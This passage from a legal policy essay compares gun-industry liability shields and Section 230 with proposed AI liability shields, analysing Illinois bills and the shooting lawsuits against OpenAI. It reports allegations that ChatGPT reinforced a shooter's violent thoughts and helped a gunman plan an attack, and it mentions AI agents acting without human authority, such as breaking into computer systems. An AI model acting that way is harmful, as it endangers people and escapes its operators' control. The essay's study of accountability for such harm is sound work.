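| | PLCAA (2005) | White House framework (March 2026) | Illinois SB 3444 (2026) |
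|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets protection | Makers and sellers of guns, ammunition and parts, and their trade associations | "AI developers", with no definition | Developers of models above 10^26 training operations or $100 million in computing cost |
| Which harms | Any harm from criminal or unlawful misuse, including a single injury | Any, apparently | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, by one of two routes |
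| Whose conduct | A third party or the plaintiff | A third party | Anyone who makes or uses a weapon of mass destruction, or a model acting without meaningful human intervention |
| What the company does in return | Gun makers, importers and dealers must hold a federal license | Nothing stated | Publishes a safety protocol, follows it until release and publishes a report, or takes an approved alternative |
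| Fault that still permits a suit | Varies by exception: a knowing breach of a gun-sales statute, negligent entrustment by a seller, some product defects | Not stated | Intent or recklessness |
| Can states reopen liability? | Yes, so far, through statutes on gun sales or marketing | Probably not through AI-specific laws; general laws remain | Yes. Illinois could repeal it, and it would not change other states' laws |

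SB 3444 also had an unusual expiry clause. The whole act would have stopped applying if the federal government adopted overlapping requirements for frontier developers, even if the federal rules contained no shield.

### OpenAI's change of position

OpenAI supported SB 3444 in the spring of 2026, and Anthropic opposed it. In April, Munis quoted an OpenAI spokesperson as saying the bill's approach reduced "the risk of serious harm from the most advanced AI systems" while still letting people and businesses use the technology. Cesar Fernandez, who leads Anthropic's work with state governments, called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability".

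In May, OpenAI rejected the liability clause in written testimony to the Illinois Senate. Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* published part of the testimony, in which Caitlin Niedermeyer wrote that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". She said that OpenAI had backed the bill because it would help align state safety rules with emerging national standards. The company had been "silent" on the safe harbor, and some people had taken that as an endorsement.

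The explanation fits the text of SB 3444 badly, although OpenAI's April statements, as Munis reported them, praised safety and transparency and did not defend the shield. The bill made publishing safety protocols a condition of getting the shield, so a developer that didn't want the protection could have published nothing and faced no penalty. Without the safe harbor, there was almost nothing in the bill to support. Transformer also reported that the bill's sponsor had called it "an initiative of OpenAI". It is less clear why the company changed its mind. Transformer suggested that it had either come to appreciate the stakes or read the political mood after critics reacted with outrage.

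The bill never left committee. Its official record, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), lists repeated deadline extensions until May 22, when the Senate sent the bill back to the Assignments Committee, where it had started.

### The audit law that Illinois passed

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed a different bill, SB 315. It began as SB 3261, which Anthropic had preferred to SB 3444 in April. SB 315 passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (Governing, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6.

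The new law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, concerns risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Its main duties fall on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. From 2028 they must publish a safety framework, comply with it, and pay for an annual audit by an outside firm in which they have no financial interest. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The state can fine violators up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

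The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) points out that the audits check whether companies comply with their own standards. A developer with an undemanding framework could therefore pass. SB 3444 had this weakness too, but under SB 315 publication is compulsory and an outsider reviews the company's conduct.

The act barely changes suits for damages. Only the Attorney General can seek the fines, and a victim can't sue merely because a developer broke the act. But the act's duties "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law", so a victim can still sue for negligence. A plaintiff might also use a company's breach of its published framework as evidence of carelessness, much as the family in the Maryland case could point to Walmart's written policy on refusing gun sales.

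Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, called the law "a serious and balanced approach" in the Daily Herald's *Illinois is showing the nation how to govern AI* and urged Congress to follow it. She praised the audits and the fines but did not discuss victims' suits.

### Should AI developers get a gun-style shield?

Supporters of shields argue that people should answer for their own acts. A developer cannot know what most of its users intend, and almost all of them are doing something lawful. Personal responsibility is an important principle, but tort law already allows for it by making liability depend on whether the developer was careless and whether the crime was foreseeable. A shield makes a difference mainly in cases where a jury might have found both. The analogy with guns is also imperfect, because a developer that runs a model on its own servers can monitor how people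 use it, while a manufacturer cannot track a rifle once it is sold. SB 3444's drafters assumed developers could do this when they asked them to describe their monitoring.

A second argument for a shield is the cost of litigation. The gun industry could point to the lawsuits cities had brought against it. The White House warned of "excessive litigation" over AI but offered no figures. SB 3444 would have protected only developers with very large models, which are generally the ones best able to afford lawyers and insurance. In May 2026, for example, Anthropic was about to raise $30 billion at a $900 billion valuation, according to Transformer. A catastrophe could still cost more than any developer can pay, but a shield leaves that loss with the victims, their insurers or the government.

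Ramakrishnan argues in the *Yale Journal on Regulation* that developers have a reason not to look for dangers in their own models, or to disclose them, if what they find can be used against them in court. Because the public depends heavily on developers to find these dangers, Ramakrishnan calls liability on its own "in certain respects perverse". The argument gives only limited support to a shield, since Ramakrishnan's remedy is regulation that applies before anything goes wrong. A law that compels testing and outside audits, as SB 315 does, reduces the incentive not to look and still lets victims sue.

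The White House wants one national standard, "not fifty discordant ones". This is a good argument for uniform rules on how developers must build and test a model, since they can hardly train a separate one for each state. It is a weaker argument for uniform rules on damages, because every national company already faces fifty versions of tort law. PLCAA is also a poor example of uniformity, since state immunity and accountability laws for gun companies still differ widely.

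Lawmakers have already proposed a shield like PLCAA for another industry. In April 2026 Senator Ted Cruz and Representative Harriet Hageman introduced the Stop Climate Shakedowns Act, which would protect energy companies from nearly all claims over climate change and end the suits now in court. *Mullenix on Industrywide Legislative Liability Immunity* (Legal Theory Blog, 2026) reproduces the abstract of an article by Linda Mullenix, a law professor at the University of Texas. She writes that the bill is "specifically modeled" on PLCAA and mirrors its findings. She argues that PLCAA, Section 230 and the energy bill are all unprincipled because they free an industry from liability without giving society anything in return. The abstract does not mention AI, but she wants Congress to repeal PLCAA partly to keep it from becoming a template for other industries.

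Her test is still useful here. Workers' compensation is the classic bargain of this kind. Employees mostly gave up the right to sue their employers over injuries, and in return they receive payments without having to prove fault. PLCAA offers victims nothing comparable. SB 3444 did require transparency reports in return for its shield, but those reports would not compensate injured people.

PLCAA's defenders could reply that the public already got something in return for the shield, because Congress found that the gun industry was heavily regulated. That finding would be harder to make about AI. The White House framework asks Congress to stop states from regulating AI development and not to create a new federal rulemaking body for AI. If Congress read "penalize" broadly and followed all of this advice, it would weaken both lawsuits and state regulation.

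In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), the law professor Zephyr Teachout makes the broader objection that AI companies want to escape law "as it normally operates". She blames Section 230 for teaching technology executives to expect this. In her account, the threat of liability works partly because investors won't fund a product that may bring enormous damages. Lawsuits also uncover facts that regulators have missed, as when failure-to-warn suits forced drugmakers to disclose risks. And if industry captures a federal regulator, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can still act.

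Her best argument is the one about hidden facts, such as those in the Remington files that the Sandy Hook families gained access to. The argument about investors is weaker for the worst outcomes, because shareholders can lose only what they put in. A disaster that does ten times the damage a company can pay for costs them no more than one that just bankrupts it.

Some opponents of shields want to make suits easier than they are now. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has drafted a model state bill that would treat frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers, unless a third party had substantially altered the model. The bill would also authorize joint and several liability, under which a victim can collect the full damages from any one of the companies responsible.

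### Washington's turn toward liability

By the autumn of 2026, the idea that lawsuits could make AI safer had support in both parties. The reasoning, set out in August in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), was that a company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to test for it before release. In October, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks were arguing that existing liability law would work better than new rules. President Trump said the Justice Department should step in if models got out of hand. On October 9, after Anthropic disclosed a breach, the president's new AI task force warned developers to report incidents immediately and "remedy any and all harm".

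The October statements are compatible with the March framework, although they sound like its opposite. The March sentence concerned people who misuse models, while the October statements were mostly about models acting without human authority. Cooper and colleagues had noticed in March that the framework barely covered the second problem. An administration could consistently hold developers responsible when a model acts on its own and still protect them when a criminal uses a model that follows instructions. In practice the two cases will be hard to separate, since a model's behavior depends on both the developer's design and the user's instructions.

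Support for liability also does not guarantee that the law will impose it. Legal experts told Eastland that existing cybersecurity and product liability laws may be too weak, and that few precedents establish who pays when an AI agent causes damage. If the administration relies on existing law and rejects new rules, the courts will have to settle these questions case by case.

Cruz, who co-sponsored the energy bill, is also negotiating an AI bill with the Senate Republican leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that the bill would require developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, let the government block the release of some unsafe models, and override state AI laws. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September. The report called the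 developers' obligation a "duty of care", a term from negligence law, but did not establish whether victims could sue over a breach. If they could not, and the bill also displaced state tort claims, it would work as a liability shield.

Other members of Congress want to expand liability. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a bipartisan group of senators who favor holding both makers and users of advanced models civilly and criminally liable for the models' misuse, which is close to the reverse of PLCAA. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports on a House Democrat's draft that would make it easier for injured people to sue developers for damages.

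Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms and take control in January 2027. EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that Democrats plan to require independent testing of advanced systems and may clarify when AI companies are responsible for harm. Reuters did not identify a bill, and any bill that passes will need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

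## How the shooting suits against OpenAI would fare under each shield

While Congress debates new rules, existing law governs the lawsuits against OpenAI over two shootings. The plaintiffs say that both attackers used ChatGPT beforehand and that OpenAI shares the blame.

### What the plaintiffs allege

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then killed five students and a staff member at the local secondary school before killing herself. About two dozen other people were injured.

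It is undisputed that OpenAI banned Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025, eight months before the attack, and did not tell the police. She opened a second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the shooting. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the authorities.

The parties dispute how OpenAI made that decision. The plaintiffs allege that its automated systems flagged the account for planning gun violence, that its investigators judged the threat credible and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, and that the company's leaders overruled them. Complaints filed in September also blame Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, according to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026). The plaintiffs make this accusation "on information and belief",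 meaning they think it is true but don't yet have direct proof. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, said it was "absolutely false" that Lehane took part and denied that public relations influenced the decision. His statement, as Bond quotes it, doesn't address whether the investigators recommended calling the police.

Seven families sued OpenAI in federal court in San Francisco in April, accusing it of negligence, supplying a defective product, and aiding and abetting the shooting. According to one complaint, quoted in NPR's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026), GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, "was built to accept, reinforce, and elaborate users' violent thoughts". Thirty more people who were at the school sued on September 2. British Columbia's premier blamed OpenAI for the new suits, saying it had walked away from mediation,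 according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). The province filed its own suit later that month.

OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the victims' suits, arguing that the cases belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). Public reports showed no ruling on the motions by early December.

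On December 3, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ruled on a side issue, ordering the release of most of the shooter's chat logs. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that she found no compelling reason to keep them all secret. She said a central issue in the cases is how ChatGPT responded to someone who "identified herself as a minor struggling with mental health issues." This was not a finding that OpenAI did anything wrong.

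The other shooting took place at Florida State University in April 2025. The widow of a man killed there alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports the company's defense that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports her argument that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct. Florida's attorney general is also conducting a criminal investigation of OpenAI over the shooting. OpenAI can less easily claim ignorance in the Tumbler Ridge cases, because it had already banned that shooter.

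### Why Section 230 fits chatbots badly

Under Section 230, courts may not treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a man libels his neighbor on Facebook, the neighbor can sue him but not Facebook.

Section 230's protection extends well beyond libel. In *Herrick v. Grindr*, Herrick's former boyfriend impersonated him on a dating app. More than a thousand strangers responded, and many harassed Herrick at home and at work. He argued that the app was defective because it lacked common safety features. The Second Circuit rejected the claim in 2019. According to *Circumventing Section 230* (Duffield, 2021), the court reasoned that the missing features mattered only because they might have kept the former boyfriend's posts off the app.

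But a service has no protection for material it helped to create. The statute defines a content provider as anyone responsible, even "in part", for creating or developing the information. The company's own model generates a chatbot's answers. Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230 as a congressman, said in 2023 that it "will not be a defense" when someone challenges content that ChatGPT created, according to Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online*.

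In *Section 230 protected social media companies from legal responsibility for misinformation* (Nolan, 2025), Fordham law professor Chinmayi Sharma says that Section 230 immunity often survives when an AI system only pulls out quotations or sources, as a search engine does. Some courts have also protected services whose algorithms handle all user content neutrally, and a developer could argue that its model processes prompts the same way. That argument seems weak for a chatbot that writes several original paragraphs in reply to one sentence.

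AI companies have avoided testing whether Section 230 covers their models' output. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host sued because ChatGPT had falsely connected him to an embezzlement scheme. OpenAI did not invoke Section 230. It won on defamation grounds, arguing that no reasonable reader would have taken the output as a statement of fact. *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability* (Tran 2026) suggests that companies fear a ruling that a model's output is not speech, because they could then lose the First Amendment defense too. That may be right, but OpenAI also had the simpler reason that it could win without Section 230.

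Plaintiffs have sued over chatbots as defective products rather than over harmful speech. The family of Sewell Setzer III took this approach in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* after the 14-year-old killed himself in 2024, following months of conversations with a chatbot. The company did not raise Section 230, according to a researcher who worked on the case against it. It did raise free speech, but the judge said it had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech". The judge only allowed the claims to proceed, so Tran overstates the ruling in writing that the court resolved the case "cleanly as a design defect". NPR reported in April 2026 that the parties were in settlement talks.

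### Should Congress write a new immunity?

*Learning From Section 230*, the March 18, 2026 Senate testimony of Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues against a liability shield for AI companies. Carson says that Section 230 stopped courts from working out liability rules case by case, and that the industry it protected then became too powerful for Congress to change the law. When Congress passed it in 1996, only 16 percent of Americans had internet access and Google did not exist, so legislators could not have known what they were protecting. He thinks legislators know just as little about AI now. Carson would accept federal preemption of state AI laws if Congress replaced them with measures such as adjustable safety standards, independent audits and compulsory liability insurance.

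He also equates the preemption proposals before Congress with immunity. That is too broad, because preemption can leave ordinary injury law in place. The White House framework, published two days after he testified, recommended keeping general state laws.

Jess Miers, a law professor at the University of Akron, wants a new immunity designed for generative AI. She agrees that Section 230 doesn't cover chatbot output, because developers shape what their systems write. But users shape it too, and she told Reason that it is "hard to justify" liability when a company has reasonable safeguards and a user deliberately gets around them. A jury in a negligence case would already consider those safeguards. Her immunity would therefore mostly let judges dismiss such cases early rather than leave them to juries, which is also much of PLCAA's value to gun companies.

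Duffield, a policy analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, uses PLCAA to defend Section 230. Senator Ted Cruz had complained that technology companies have an immunity "enjoyed by no other industry", much as Senator Feinstein had said of gun companies in 2005. Duffield replies that PLCAA is a close parallel. He argues that although both laws protect companies, the real beneficiaries are individuals, who need guns or publishing tools to exercise a constitutional right.

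Duffield wrote about platforms in January 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT appeared, and his argument doesn't transfer easily to chatbots. He defends immunity for neutral tools whose providers "do not take part in the creation of the content in question", and a chatbot company would usually fail that condition. A later Cato Institute paper mentions generative AI and calls for a "stable speech-protective liability framework" as the technology develops.

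### The Tumbler Ridge claims under four rules

Applying four rules to the same allegations shows how much depends on a shield's wording. This analysis does not predict how the suits will end, because a court may find that the facts differ from the allegations or may apply the law of British Columbia.

**Ordinary negligence.** People usually have no legal duty to protect strangers from someone else's crime, but courts make exceptions for some relationships. In *Tarasoff v. Regents* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a psychotherapist who concludes that a patient is dangerous must take reasonable steps to protect the likely victim. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs need a court to extend that duty, or a similar one, to a chatbot company. The alleged recommendation from OpenAI's investigators would help them a great deal, because it would show that the company's specialists had taken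 this threat seriously.

The plaintiffs would have difficulty proving causation. They would have to show that a report to the police in June 2025 would probably have prevented a shooting the following February, and nobody knows what the police would have done with it. In April 2026, OpenAI described its policy as notifying the police of an "imminent and credible" risk, and it could argue that a threat eight months away wasn't imminent. For the product claim, the plaintiffs would have to show that ChatGPT's answers made the attack more likely, so the chat logs matter more to that claim than to the one about the police. Despite these obstacles, no special rule would stop the case from reaching a jury.

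If Congress copied PLCAA and replaced "firearm" with "AI model", the law would bar the suits only if the deaths resulted from criminal or unlawful misuse of the model. Van Rootselaar killed people with guns, and talking to a chatbot about violence isn't always a crime, so the plaintiffs could argue that the ban doesn't reach them. They might well lose, because in the Walmart case a minor rule about firing guns on private land was enough to bring a suicide within PLCAA.

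The plaintiffs would then need an exception, and negligent entrustment is the most natural candidate. After June 2025, OpenAI had a warning about one particular person, as the Missouri pawnshop did. The entrustment claim may even fit a chatbot better than a gun, because OpenAI keeps control of its model, whereas a shop gives up the pistol it sells. But unlike the pawnshop, OpenAI refused to keep serving the customer. The claim would therefore depend on her second account, and on whether OpenAI should have recognized her when she came back. Conversations before the company had any warning wouldn't count. The failure to call the police, which is the center of the case, wouldn't count either, because negligent entrustment covers supplying someone with a product, not keeping silent about her.

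The predicate exception would help the plaintiffs little, because few AI statutes fit. California's SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots to have crisis-prevention protocols, but these cover users who may harm themselves, and the law took effect only in January 2026. The new Illinois audit law covers only larger disasters. A general consumer law might work, as it did for the Sandy Hook families. Florida already alleges, in a separate suit, that OpenAI falsely marketed ChatGPT as safe. But the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs would have to connect such marketing to the massacre, which looks very hard.

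A statute requiring AI companies to report credible threats would be a much better predicate. Tim Marple, formerly of OpenAI's investigations team, has called for one. Congress would still have to write the exception to cover laws on how a company runs its service, since the gun law's exception covers only laws on sales and marketing.

The remaining claims would probably fail. In design-defect suits, PLCAA treats a deliberate crime as the sole cause of the harm, and an AI version of that rule would defeat the claim about GPT-4o's design. The aiding and abetting claim would have to meet the standard that defeated Mexico's suit against gun companies, which requires that the company wanted the crime to succeed. OpenAI's ban of the shooter's account is strong evidence that it did not want this.

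A shield copied from PLCAA would also not block lawsuits in Canada, since the Congressional Research Service describes the gun law as barring suits "in federal or state court". The family of Maya Gebala, a 12-year-old whom the shooter badly wounded, had already sued in British Columbia before the California cases began, according to CBC News' *Family of Tumbler Ridge shooting victim suing OpenAI*. If OpenAI succeeded in moving the California cases there, the shield would not apply to them, although the victims might still need an American court's help to collect any damages.

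**Section 230.** The product claim concerns ChatGPT's answers, which OpenAI's own system wrote, so the statute probably offers no defense. The claim about the police concerns what the shooter typed, and she was clearly "another" provider of information. But a duty to call the police would not make OpenAI the publisher of her words. In *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016), the Ninth Circuit allowed a similar claim against a modeling website that allegedly knew two men were using it to find victims and warned nobody. OpenAI's best use of the statute may be against the claim that it should have blocked the second account, which resembles the failed complaint about Grindr's safety features. However, Grindr showed the false profiles to other people, while only ChatGPT responded to the Tumbler Ridge shooter.

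Illinois SB 3444, which failed, would have left these suits under negligence law. Tumbler Ridge had eight murder victims and about two dozen wounded, far short of the bill's threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries. Adding all thirty September plaintiffs as seriously injured survivors would bring the total to only about 62. The bill also did not cover ordinary shootings, however deadly.

A copy of the gun law would therefore protect OpenAI most in these cases. SB 3444's shield against liability for catastrophes would protect it least, even though it sounds the broadest.

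### Where the comparison with guns breaks down

OpenAI was already monitoring its users for signs of violence, and its system found this user. The company can also change its product after release, and it says it has since improved how ChatGPT responds to signs of distress. The gun analogy works better for developers that publish their models for anyone to download, because they can't monitor or withdraw those copies.

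Duffield, writing about social media, answers that the ability to police misuse should not create a duty to do so. In the 1990s, one court excused an online service that didn't review users' posts, and another later held a service liable for a user's post because it moderated its message boards. Congress passed Section 230 partly in response. Ramakrishnan's worry about safety testing applies here too, since a developer that fears lawsuits over flagged accounts may flag fewer of them.

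Violence is also hard to predict. If one user in a million were planning an attack, a screening system that classified 99 percent of people correctly would flag about 10,000 harmless users for every real attacker. Reporting them would expose thousands to police attention over fiction, dark jokes or private despair, and some who need help might stop asking for it. Kwon says that OpenAI's teams try to spot warning signs while protecting users' privacy. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told NPR that what leads someone to commit an atrocity "is often not clear", and he worries that strict rules would make chatbots less useful to people who need them.

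These are good reasons not to require a report about every flagged account. They are less persuasive here, because human reviewers allegedly singled out this user and recommended a report. Supporters of a shield can still reply that a jury would see only the one case that ended in murder, not the thousands of similar conversations that no violence followed.

A chatbot also answers its user, which a rifle cannot do. Jay Edelson, the lead lawyer for the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs, contrasts using ChatGPT with "typing into Google" to ask where to buy a gun, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuits Linked to Shooting at Canadian School* (2026). If the logs show ChatGPT encouraging the shooter, OpenAI will have difficulty describing the harm as entirely someone else's doing, but if they show it mostly discouraging her, the comparison with a neutral tool becomes more plausible.

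Congress justified PLCAA partly by the constitutional right to own guns. No amendment specifically protects AI, but Goldman thinks suits like these are really about regulating speech. That argument may prove strong, but if a chatbot's words are protected speech, developers can already rely on the First Amendment and have less need for a statute. Another difference is that licensed gun dealers must check buyers' backgrounds, so anyone legally barred from owning a gun should fail the check at every shop. Van Rootselaar's ban from ChatGPT did not keep her off even that one service. Stricter identity checks might have, but they would also end anonymous use for everyone else.

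Many suits against AI companies concern suicides, which are usually not crimes, so a shield copied from the gun law would often not block them. It would also offer little protection when an AI agent breaks into a computer system without anyone telling it to, because no person would have misused the agent.
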